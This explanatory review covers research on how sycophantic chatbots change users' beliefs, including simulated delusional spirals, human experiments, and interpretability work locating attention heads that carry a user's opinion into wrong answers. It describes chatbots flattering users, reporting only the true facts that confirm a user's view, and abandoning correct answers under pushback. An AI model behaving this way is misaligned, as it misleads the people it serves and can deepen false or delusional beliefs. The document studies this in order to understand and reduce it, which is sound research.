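# Explaining how chatbots change beliefs: research on model internals, human studies and deployment logs

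## What has to be explained, and the three places to look

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Many people ask chatbots for advice, and some confide in them. A common complaint is that chatbots agree with users too readily. Researchers want to know whether that agreement changes what people believe and, if so, how.

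In *Chatbot psychosis*, the psychologists Kumari and Otermans (2026) describe the sequence at its worst. A person shares a belief, and the chatbot replies coherently, matches the person's tone and affirms the belief. Over many sessions it brings up personal details and earlier conversations, which can give the person the false impression that it understands and agrees, and the person's conviction grows. This description is based on self-reports and press accounts, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Most experiments study milder effects, such as a person becoming a little surer that they were right in a quarrel.

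Validation is a reply that affirms what the user has said or believes, whether or not it is right. A user who writes that the Earth orbits the Sun and reads "Yes, exactly" has received appropriate validation. Sycophancy is validation that the model gives only because the user stated or implied a view. To test for it, a researcher can ask a model whether a business plan is sound, then ask again and add "I'm convinced it is". If the answer moves from doubt to praise, the praise is sycophantic. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites earlier research that traces sycophancy, at least in part, to training on human ratings that reward agreeable answers.

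*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, divides sycophancy as users perceive it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People rated high-sycophancy chatbots above low-sycophancy ones on all three, by about 2.2 standard deviations for agreement, 1.9 for obsequiousness and 0.5 for excitement. So if a sycophantic chatbot changes beliefs in an experiment, the experimenter still has to work out which of the three caused the change. Belief change here means the difference in a person's rated belief or certainty before and after talking to a chatbot, compared with a control group.

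### Three links

The process from model to belief and back has three links.

1. Internal state to reply. The model's internal computations turn the user's message into a text.
2. Reply to belief. The user reads the text and becomes more certain, less certain, or neither.
3. Belief to next message. What the user now believes shapes what the user types next. That message becomes part of the input for the next reply, which closes the loop.

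Researchers who study model internals (the numerical states and components that produce the replies) can observe and alter the first link, but their experiments usually involve no user. Researchers who run experiments with people can measure the second link, but they mostly don't examine the model's internals. Analysts of deployment logs (records of real conversations in ordinary use) have the text of the whole loop in order, including some logs from people who developed delusions. But they can't observe belief directly, and a user may type "you're right" out of politeness or stop typing out of boredom.

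### Tools for the first link

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

This running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, where later components can read whatever earlier ones write. The feed-forward block transforms the information at each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mix of information to the current position. When a user writes "I'm sure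 the answer is B", attention heads can carry information from that remark to the position where the reply begins.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state causes a difference in output. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.20 when the user states no opinion, and 0.80 when the user says they favour that answer. A researcher reruns the neutral prompt but replaces the output of one attention head with its values from the run where the user stated an opinion. If the probability rises to 0.65, the patch has recovered (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75 of the difference. Barez and colleagues present this ratio using honesty and sycophancy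 as an example of two contrasting behaviours. They warn that it becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero.

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with zero or an average and checks whether the sycophancy disappears. If it does, the component mattered, but the component may have mattered even if the sycophancy persists, since models often have redundant routes to the same output.

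A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal states, for instance whether the user has voiced an opinion. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers of the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and count only the margin by which the first outperforms it.

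To build a steering vector, a researcher records a model's internal states on sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, averages each set and subtracts the non-sycophantic average from the sycophantic one. Adding the vector to the residual stream while the model writes should push replies towards sycophancy, and subtracting it should push them away. A multiplier sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, the vector has a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that the added vector may disturb several features at once, and that a vector from one model or one kind of prompt may fail on another.

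These tools need access to internal states, so outside researchers work mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The tools also suit short answers better than long ones, because most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token. Barez and colleagues describe explaining behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining challenge. Validation is often behaviour of this kind, since a reply can open with a doubt and end in praise.

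### Tools for the second link

Researchers randomise a study by assigning participants to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in everything except the treatment. Without randomisation, people who use agreeable chatbots would differ in other ways from people who do not, since people who are already convinced may seek out agreement. A control group, which does not get the treatment, shows what would have happened anyway. This matters because ratings can drift just because a person has spent ten minutes thinking about the question.

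The choice of comparison can reverse the interpretation. In the estimates of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chats with a baseline model appear to have made people lean less towards the side they already favoured, relative to a control group, while chats with a more sycophantic model left them roughly where the control group was. The sycophantic model therefore seems to have failed to moderate people's views rather than polarised them. Comparing only the two chatbots would make sycophancy look polarising.

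A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Social psychologists often measure a supposed mediator alongside the outcome and check statistically whether it accounts for the effect. *Establishing a Causal Chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) objects that this evidence is essentially correlational, so a third variable may drive both the mediator and the outcome. When researchers can both measure and manipulate the mediator, the paper recommends one experiment to test whether the cause changes the mediator and another to test whether changing the mediator changes the outcome.

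Their example is Word, Zanna and Cooper's 1974 study of interviews. In the first experiment, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants and behaved more distantly towards the Black ones, which linked the applicant's race to the interviewer's behaviour. In the second, interviewers gave some white applicants the same distant treatment, and those applicants performed worse than white applicants who were treated less distantly, which linked the interviewer's behaviour to the applicant's performance.

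Research on chatbots can copy this design almost exactly, with text in place of the interviewer's manner. One experiment alters a model's internals and records the replies, and another shows people those replies and measures their beliefs. Text suits this design better than body language because a researcher can record all of it and show it again word for word. But Spencer and colleagues say the mediator that one experiment measures must be the same variable that the other manipulates. If interpretability researchers score one-word answers to quiz questions while psychologists test warm paragraphs about a quarrel, their results cannot be combined, even if both teams call their subject sycophancy.

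Mediation analysis also works inside a model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats an internal activation as the mediator. Researchers change the input, say from a positive review to a negative one, and separate the part of the output change that passes through the activation from the part that doesn't. Internals can thus mediate the effect of a message on the reply, and the reply can mediate the effect of internals on the user's belief.

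### Joining the links

Let M be an internal mechanism, T the text of the reply and B the user's belief afterwards. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defined an intervention as forcing a variable to a chosen value while leaving every other process in the system unchanged. The usual notation today is do(M). For a single exchange,

P(B | do(M)) = Σ_T P(B | do(T)) × P(T | do(M))

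where Σ_T means a sum over every possible text. The left-hand side is the probability of a given belief once researchers have set the mechanism to a given state. On the right, P(T | do(M)) is the probability of each text with the mechanism in that state. Interpretability researchers estimate it by altering the model and collecting its replies. P(B | do(T)) is the probability of the belief when people receive that text, whatever produced it, and experiments with people estimate that. Deployment logs give neither factor directly, because nobody intervened. They do show which messages people send and which replies they get, and so which texts are worth testing.

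By ordinary probability, P(B | do(M)) = Σ_T P(B | T, do(M)) × P(T | do(M)). *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) takes the same first step in a related proof. P(B | do(T)) can replace the first factor in the sum if two conditions hold. First, the mechanism must affect the belief only through the text, which is true because the user sees only the text. Second, nothing else may influence both the text and the belief. The user's own message can violate this second condition, since a person who is already convinced writes more emphatically and gets a different reply as a result. The formula therefore holds for a fixed message, or separately for each message that users send.

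An invented example shows how the factors combine. Every reply is either validating or challenging, and a steering vector raises the share of validating replies from 50 to 80 per cent. Of the people who read a validating reply, 60 per cent end up certain, against 40 per cent of those who read a challenging one. The share of people who end up certain then rises from 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so a 30-point shift in the replies produces a 6-point shift in certainty. Detecting those 6 points directly would take about eleven times as many participants as detecting the 20-point gap between readers of the two kinds of reply.

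The sorting may mislead if steered validation reads differently from ordinary validation (more gushing, say), because researchers measured the 60 per cent on ordinary replies and it may not apply to steered ones. The formula also supports the argument that the text alone is enough to predict beliefs, though researchers disagree about this.

In a long conversation, the user's messages affect T. The chatbot's tenth reply depends on what the user typed before it, which depends on how the earlier replies changed the user's beliefs. Researchers therefore can't estimate P(T | do(M)) from the model alone. They need people to talk to the model, or a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the part of a person. They also can't give every participant the same script, because a fixed tenth reply would ignore what the person had just written.

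### Which belief change?

Studies often merge three outcomes under B. One is a more extreme attitude, as when a person who rated their support for a policy at 7 out of 10 now rates it at 9. Another is greater certainty, as when the rating stays at 7 but the person goes from fairly sure to completely sure. Either can happen without the other, but some measures don't separate them. On tasks with more than two possible answers, the polarisation measure in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* records how certain people are that the correct answer lies on the side they already leaned towards. A rise could reflect greater certainty, a more extreme estimate, or both.

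*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes certainty from accuracy. Its 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and the researchers planned a separate comparison of confidence among those who never found it. Someone in that group could become more confident in a wrong guess without changing it.

A high score on a certainty scale does not establish a clinical delusion, which psychiatrists define as a belief held with fixed conviction against contrary evidence. The cases that Kumari and Otermans collect include users who believed that they had made a world-changing discovery, that the chatbot was a deity or in love with them, or that it was spying on them. Some had no known history of mental disorder. "Chatbot psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and Kumari and Otermans found no epidemiological studies of how common it is.

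The median participant in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* finished in 5.4 minutes. A rise in confidence over so short a session could be the first step towards a delusion, or it could fade within hours. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to induce a delusion, so evidence on delusions has to come largely from case reports and logs, which have no randomised control group.

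## What formal models of a rational user predict

Researchers can try to induce a delusion in a simulated person. Several groups have modelled a user who reasons flawlessly while talking to a sycophantic chatbot, and worked out what that user comes to believe. If even this user ends up certain of something false, faulty reasoning isn't needed to explain why real people do.

Flawless reasoning here means following Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

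odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A user who is 60 per cent sure that her business plan is sound has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If a chatbot makes an encouraging point, and she thinks such a reply is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is sound than if it isn't, her odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. If she treats each reply as independent evidence, ten of them raise her odds to 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 86.5, a probability of 98.9 per cent.

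Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the replies depend on the plan, when they may depend only on what she said about it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term correlation neglect for this kind of error, in which a person treats agreement between two connected sources as independent corroboration. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their model, a report that only relays old evidence should not change a Bayesian's belief.

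A more suspicious user gives less weight to the replies. Suppose she thinks that a share s of them validate the plan automatically, and that the rest validate it 60 per cent of the time if it is sound and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a validating reply is then (s + 0.6(1 − s)) / (s + 0.4(1 − s)), which falls from 1.5 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1.

| How the user treats ten validating replies | Likelihood ratio per reply | Belief afterwards |
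|---|---|---|
| All are independent evidence | 1.5 | 98.9% |
| Half are automatic | 1.14 | 85% |
| Four in five are automatic | 1.05 | 70% |
| All are automatic | 1 | 60% |

People may also discount what a chatbot says without any theory of why it agrees with them. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and estimated that they gave its information 0.285 of the weight a Bayesian would. At that weight, the user in the example ends at about 83 per cent. The questions involved no flattery, so the figure may not apply to chatbots that flatter. Discounting can also reduce accuracy when the chatbot is right. Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points among people who used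 GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models.

### A simulated conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in a simulation. The simulated user considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. In the simulated world, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

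1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of data, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it makes whichever report, true or false, most confirms the opinion she has just stated.
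4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot was impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that the chatbot replies sycophantically in any round. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates from 0 to 100 per cent. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

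A single report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the business example, so the user becomes 99 per cent confident in the falsehood once reports for it outnumber reports for the truth by twelve. With an impartial chatbot this happens only by chance, with a probability below (2/3)¹², or 0.8 per cent. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were significantly more frequent at a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent than with an impartial chatbot. Solving their model directly gives a spiral probability of about 3 per cent at that rate, even for a conversation of unlimited length. At a rate of 100 per cent, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. The replies then carry no information about vaccines, and the user drifts towards whichever side her early statements happened to favour.

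False reports alone could explain some of this. To check, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made random reports at the same rates, regardless of what the user had said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. The original chatbot's extra spirals come from the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's choice of report.

The researchers then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true reports. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly above the baseline even at a rate of 10 per cent. The chatbot can still choose which of its two pieces of data to report. At least one of them points to the falsehood 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who says that vaccines are dangerous hears a true fact that supports her view in 64 per cent of sycophantic replies, compared with 40 per cent of impartial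 ones.

Another version of the user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, and infers the rate as they talk. Spirals were still significantly more common than the baseline at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 per cent, but became less frequent from 60 per cent upwards, because constant flattery is easy to detect. They were also far rarer overall than for naive users. According to PPC Land's *always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users mit model finds*, a trade-press report, the chart's scale stops at 1.5 per cent for informed users and 60 per cent for naive ones.

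The low ceiling is a mathematical result. A Bayesian user who starts at 50 per cent and has the right model of how the chatbot behaves can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The large effects therefore occur only when the user is wrong about the chatbot. The naive user is an "ideal Bayesian" in the sense that she reasons perfectly, but she starts from a false premise about the chatbot.

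Combining the two remedies did not eliminate spirals either. With an informed user and a chatbot restricted to the truth, spirals were significantly more common than at baseline when the sycophancy rate was 20 per cent or more. With this user, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them.

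### Certainty without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. A user has several hypotheses about how something works, picks one in proportion to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores this and gives an example drawn from the world. A sycophantic chatbot gives the kind of example she would expect to see if her hypothesis were right. Write p(h) for her belief in a hypothesis h before the example d, and p(h | d) for her belief after it. Averaged over the examples she might receive,

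average of p(h | d) = Σ_d [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The term in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The p(d) inside it is how likely she thought the example was, and the p(d) outside is how likely the chatbot is to produce it. These are equal because the chatbot generates its examples from her own beliefs, so they cancel, and on average her beliefs don't change.

Her belief still moves. Suppose she gives one hypothesis 60 per cent and its only rival 40 per cent, and that three times in five an example fits the hypothesis that generated it. She then has a 52 per cent chance of seeing an example that raises her belief in the first hypothesis to 69.2 per cent, and a 48 per cent chance of seeing one that lowers it to 50 per cent. Weighted by those chances, her average belief afterwards is still exactly 60 per cent. If 100 such users carry on indefinitely, about 60 become certain of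 the first hypothesis and about 40 of the second, whichever is true. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 would converge on the truth.

This is milder than the sycophancy in the simulation, where the chatbot always picks the report that most confirms the user's belief and so tends to push users further in the direction they already lean. Users end up certain in both models, but only the simulated chatbot shifts the average belief of users who start out leaning one way.

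Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers assigned the 557 participants to five conditions.

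| Condition | What the chatbot did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Showed even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions on sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the task with no instructions on how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

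Average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and by 5.4 in the default one. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and by 56.8 with random sequences. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones, although both kinds of sequence were true examples.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming groups was not statistically significant. The researchers also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin when only 5.9 per cent of the default group found the rule. Dropout was also uneven, as 16.1 per cent of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating,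 compared with 1.8 per cent of the confirming group. Finally, the task was a number puzzle in which participants had nothing personal at stake.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The models predict that one-sided evidence makes people more certain of what they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides a demanding test of this, with 1,510 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Its baseline chatbot was one-sided, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favouring the participant's initial leaning. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent expected the chats to polarise choices. The chats instead had the moderating effect described earlier, bringing the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, as the models would predict, but they don't predict the effect itself.

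The likely explanation is that both models assume every supporting fact is new to the user. Suppose a chatbot raises six points for a user's view and four against, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. A user who starts out 60 per cent confident in her view and counts all ten points rises to 77 per cent. If she had already thought of the six supporting points, only the four objections are new, and she should fall to 23 per cent. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that the chatbot brought up enough neglected considerations to outweigh its agreeable framing. A chatbot that favours a user's view can therefore moderate that view if she already knows the arguments for it.

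*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found less of an effect than the models might suggest. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between more and less sycophantic chatbots. But this measure ignores the direction of change, so the frequencies could be equal even if ratings moved towards the user's view with one chatbot and away from it with another.

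In the Bayesian models, evidence also never loses its effect, so the hundredth reply adds to the first. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a pull back towards the user's baseline belief. This pull competes with feedback, whose strength is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. If the feedback is weaker than the pull, belief returns to its baseline however long the conversation lasts. Above a threshold, a small initial leaning grows into near-certainty. On this account, moderate sycophancy might greatly affect a few people while leaving most unaffected, whereas in the simulation even a rate of 10 per cent does some harm. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate either quantity from real users, so the threshold has no known value.

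Some evidence suggests that influence does fade. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. They estimated that the influence of a chatbot's delusional message on the user's later messages halves in less than one user turn. If validation faded that fast in the business example, the user would level off at about 75 per cent. But they also found that the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so the simulation may understate how long a real chatbot keeps a false idea going.

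The rational user also has no feelings. Kindness doesn't make her trust the chatbot, and she doesn't want any particular claim to be true. Warmth can affect her only as evidence, although experiments suggest that one-sided facts and warm validation affect people differently. She has no friends, newspapers or doctor to tell her she is wrong. In the simulation, an independent source that was right 60% of the time would steadily pull her back towards the truth. A person who withdraws from other people loses that correction, and the models can't represent this withdrawal.

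### Quantities to measure

The models depend on two numbers that researchers can estimate. One is the rate at which chatbots select evidence to suit the user. Chandra and colleagues take a figure of 50 to 70 per cent from earlier work by Fanous and colleagues, who tested models on mathematical and medical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, that work found that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 per cent. Neither figure measures the selection of evidence. The 62 per cent figure in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closer. If an impartial chatbot would split its considerations evenly, 62 per cent corresponds to a sycophancy rate of 24 per cent, well below the range Chandra and colleagues use. This makes a model's choice of which facts to mention as important a target for research on model internals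 as its expressions of agreement.

The other number is the user's discount, meaning how much less weight they give a reply because they suspect flattery. To estimate it, researchers could have a chatbot write replies without knowing anyone's opinion, show the same replies to two groups, and tell only one group that the chatbot didn't know their opinions. If that group changes its beliefs more, the other group was discounting for flattery. Researchers can't get this number from deployment logs or model internals, because it depends on what the user believes about the chatbot.

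The models can't show how many real cases arise this way. But they give researchers a reason to study ordinary users as well as people with a history of psychosis, because a simulated user whose only weakness is one wrong assumption about the chatbot can become certain of something false.

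## Inside the model: how a user's stated opinion changes the answer

Researchers set how often the simulated chatbots flatter the user, but a real language model has no such setting, so researchers have to work out how a user's opinion changes the reply. They have mostly started with a simple case, in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question and the model repeats it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open-weight models on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. They added a line to each question, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Not all of this is sycophancy, because a model might have picked the same wrong option without the added line.

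The researchers used the logit lens to see when the choice forms. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit lens treats the residual stream after an early or middle layer as if that layer were the last, which yields provisional scores for A, B, C and D. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the scores with and without a user opinion looked alike at first and separated at around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer.

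Wang and colleagues then patched layer 32, a late layer, in Llama. Putting the state from a neutral run into a run where the user stated an opinion reduced the model's agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse patch raised agreement on neutral questions to 47 per cent. But the state at that layer is close to being the finished answer, so replacing it would be expected to change the answer, and the experiment doesn't show where in the model the opinion first had an effect.

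### Three versions of one question

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for that entry point, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They used three versions of each question, taken from the science, medicine and engineering parts of MMLU. In their example, the right answer is helium, option D.

- The plain prompt gives the question and four options. The model answers D.
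- The deceptive prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen. The model answers B.
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the two letters, so that helium is now B. The model answers B, correctly.

The prompts end partway through the model's reply, just before the answer letter, so the next token is the answer. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right on the plain prompt and wrong on the deceptive one, so every case is sycophancy in the strict sense.

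The label-swapped prompt is a control. If patching a layer of the deceptive run restores the answer D, that layer might hold the user's opinion, or it might just hold the letter the model is about to produce. In the label-swapped run, the letter changes but the user gives no opinion. A layer that affects the answer in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run must therefore hold information about the opinion.

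At each layer, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the plain run. They measured how much of the original preference this restored with the ratio introduced earlier, but using logits in place of probabilities. Here D is the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the new one:

normalised logit difference = (D after patching − D in the deceptive run) / (D in the plain run − D in the deceptive run)

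Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run. Helium is then about 55 times as likely as hydrogen in the plain run, and hydrogen is about 7 times as likely as helium in the deceptive run. If patching one layer brings D to 1, the value is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5. The patch has undone half of the opinion's effect, and helium, the right answer, is again more likely than hydrogen. For the label-swapped run, the researchers used the same formula with that run's values in place of the deceptive run's.

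In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, the effect began to rise at around layer 12. At that depth, the logit lens still gives each of the four options a probability of about 25 per cent. So the opinion reaches the last position from about layer 12, in a form that is not yet an answer, and the model retrieves an answer from layer 17 onwards. This refines the earlier account, because the late shift that Wang and colleagues saw results from a retrieval that the opinion had already biased several layers before.

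### Opinion heads

Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry the opinion to the position where the answer begins. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and Chen and colleagues patched each one's output separately. From layer 17 onwards, heads with a large effect in the deceptive run also had a large effect in the label-swapped run (a correlation of 0.85). These heads retrieve the answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, had a large effect only in the deceptive run.

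The test used only questions on which the model had followed the user. Patching the four strongest opinion heads cut the share on which it did so from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Consistent with this, a probe of the opinion heads' output could identify which answer the user had named, but not reliably which answer was right. A probe of the retrieval heads' output could identify the answer the model went on to give.

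An opinion head might carry the answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a pointer to it ("the option the user named"). To find out which, the researchers copied head outputs from one question into an unrelated one. Outputs of retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second, even though it made no sense there. Outputs of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that opinion heads carry a pointer, which later layers can turn into an answer only by attending to the original prompt.

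Ablation is a harsher test than patching because it removes everything a head does, not just the part that varies with the opinion. Ablating a single head corrected up to 44 per cent of the sycophantic answers, while at most 6 per cent of the right answers to plain questions became wrong. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophancy, also with little loss of accuracy on plain questions.

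The strongest heads were mostly the same across several kinds of prompt. In free-form trivia questions, which have no lettered options, 8 of the top 10 were the same as before. The overlap was also 8 in 10 when the user objected after the model had answered correctly, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance by writing "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen". The heads therefore don't simply copy a letter or word from the user's message.

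The pattern was more spread out in two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before answer retrieval (layers in the model) | 16 (32) | 17 (32) | 27 (42) |
| Still followed the user after patching | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |
| Sycophantic answers corrected by ablating the best single head | 44% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
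| Right answers lost by ablating one head, at most | 6% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Known answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 38.6% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

The opinion heads also exist in the version of Llama from before it was trained as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest were the same in both versions, but the ten strongest in the assistant version had, on average, more than twice the effect they had before that training. The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both versions. So assistant training strengthened an existing route from opinion to answer.

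### When the user only expresses doubt

Users often push back without offering an answer of their own. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only 4 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same, and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Some heads helped change the answer only under this kind of pushback. Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user expressed doubt.

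The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, and the model then produces a different one. The probes alone don't establish suppression, but the patching results support it. Even for factual questions, disabling the opinion heads might therefore leave another mechanism for sycophancy in place. In Gemma, pushback produced only 12 usable cases, too few to analyse.

### Sycophancy as ordinary use of context

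Models are supposed to take account of what is in the prompt. If a user writes that Wednesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, a useful assistant stops saying Wednesday. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked whether sycophancy is this same capacity applied to bad evidence. They use the term "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer in light of information in the prompt.

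The researchers first tested the behaviour of four recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each question came with a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers varied who made the claim. The models followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a friend or a stranger.

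These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that claims of expertise barely mattered. Agreement varied by no more than 4.4 per cent for any model whether users presented themselves as beginners or experts. It was 13.6 per cent higher on average when the opinion was the user's own than when it was a third person's. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Shapira and colleagues also found that reliable sources moved Llama-3.1-8B more than users did. Wording may explain some of it, because Shapira and colleagues described the source to that model as accurate, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly described a person's experience and standing.

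Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models agree in order to please. They told each model that it would be scored only on accuracy, and that either the user or only a private grader would see its answer. To check that the models took this instruction into account, they included a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence that the models don't adjust their agreement to their audience. Training on human approval could still have produced the behaviour, because a habit learned from users' ratings could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

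The models that were less likely to adopt a user's suggestion were also less likely to accept correction from credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But it followed credible sources only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, and was less likely to follow them even when they were right. A model might resist both because it is more confident in its first answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared each model with and without measures to reduce sycophancy, such as an instruction not to defer to the user. Measures that reduced deference to users also reduced deference to good sources, with correlations of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

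### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether the two behaviours share machinery, the researchers turned to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and looked for the weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) that sycophancy depends on. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated what setting it to zero would do:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

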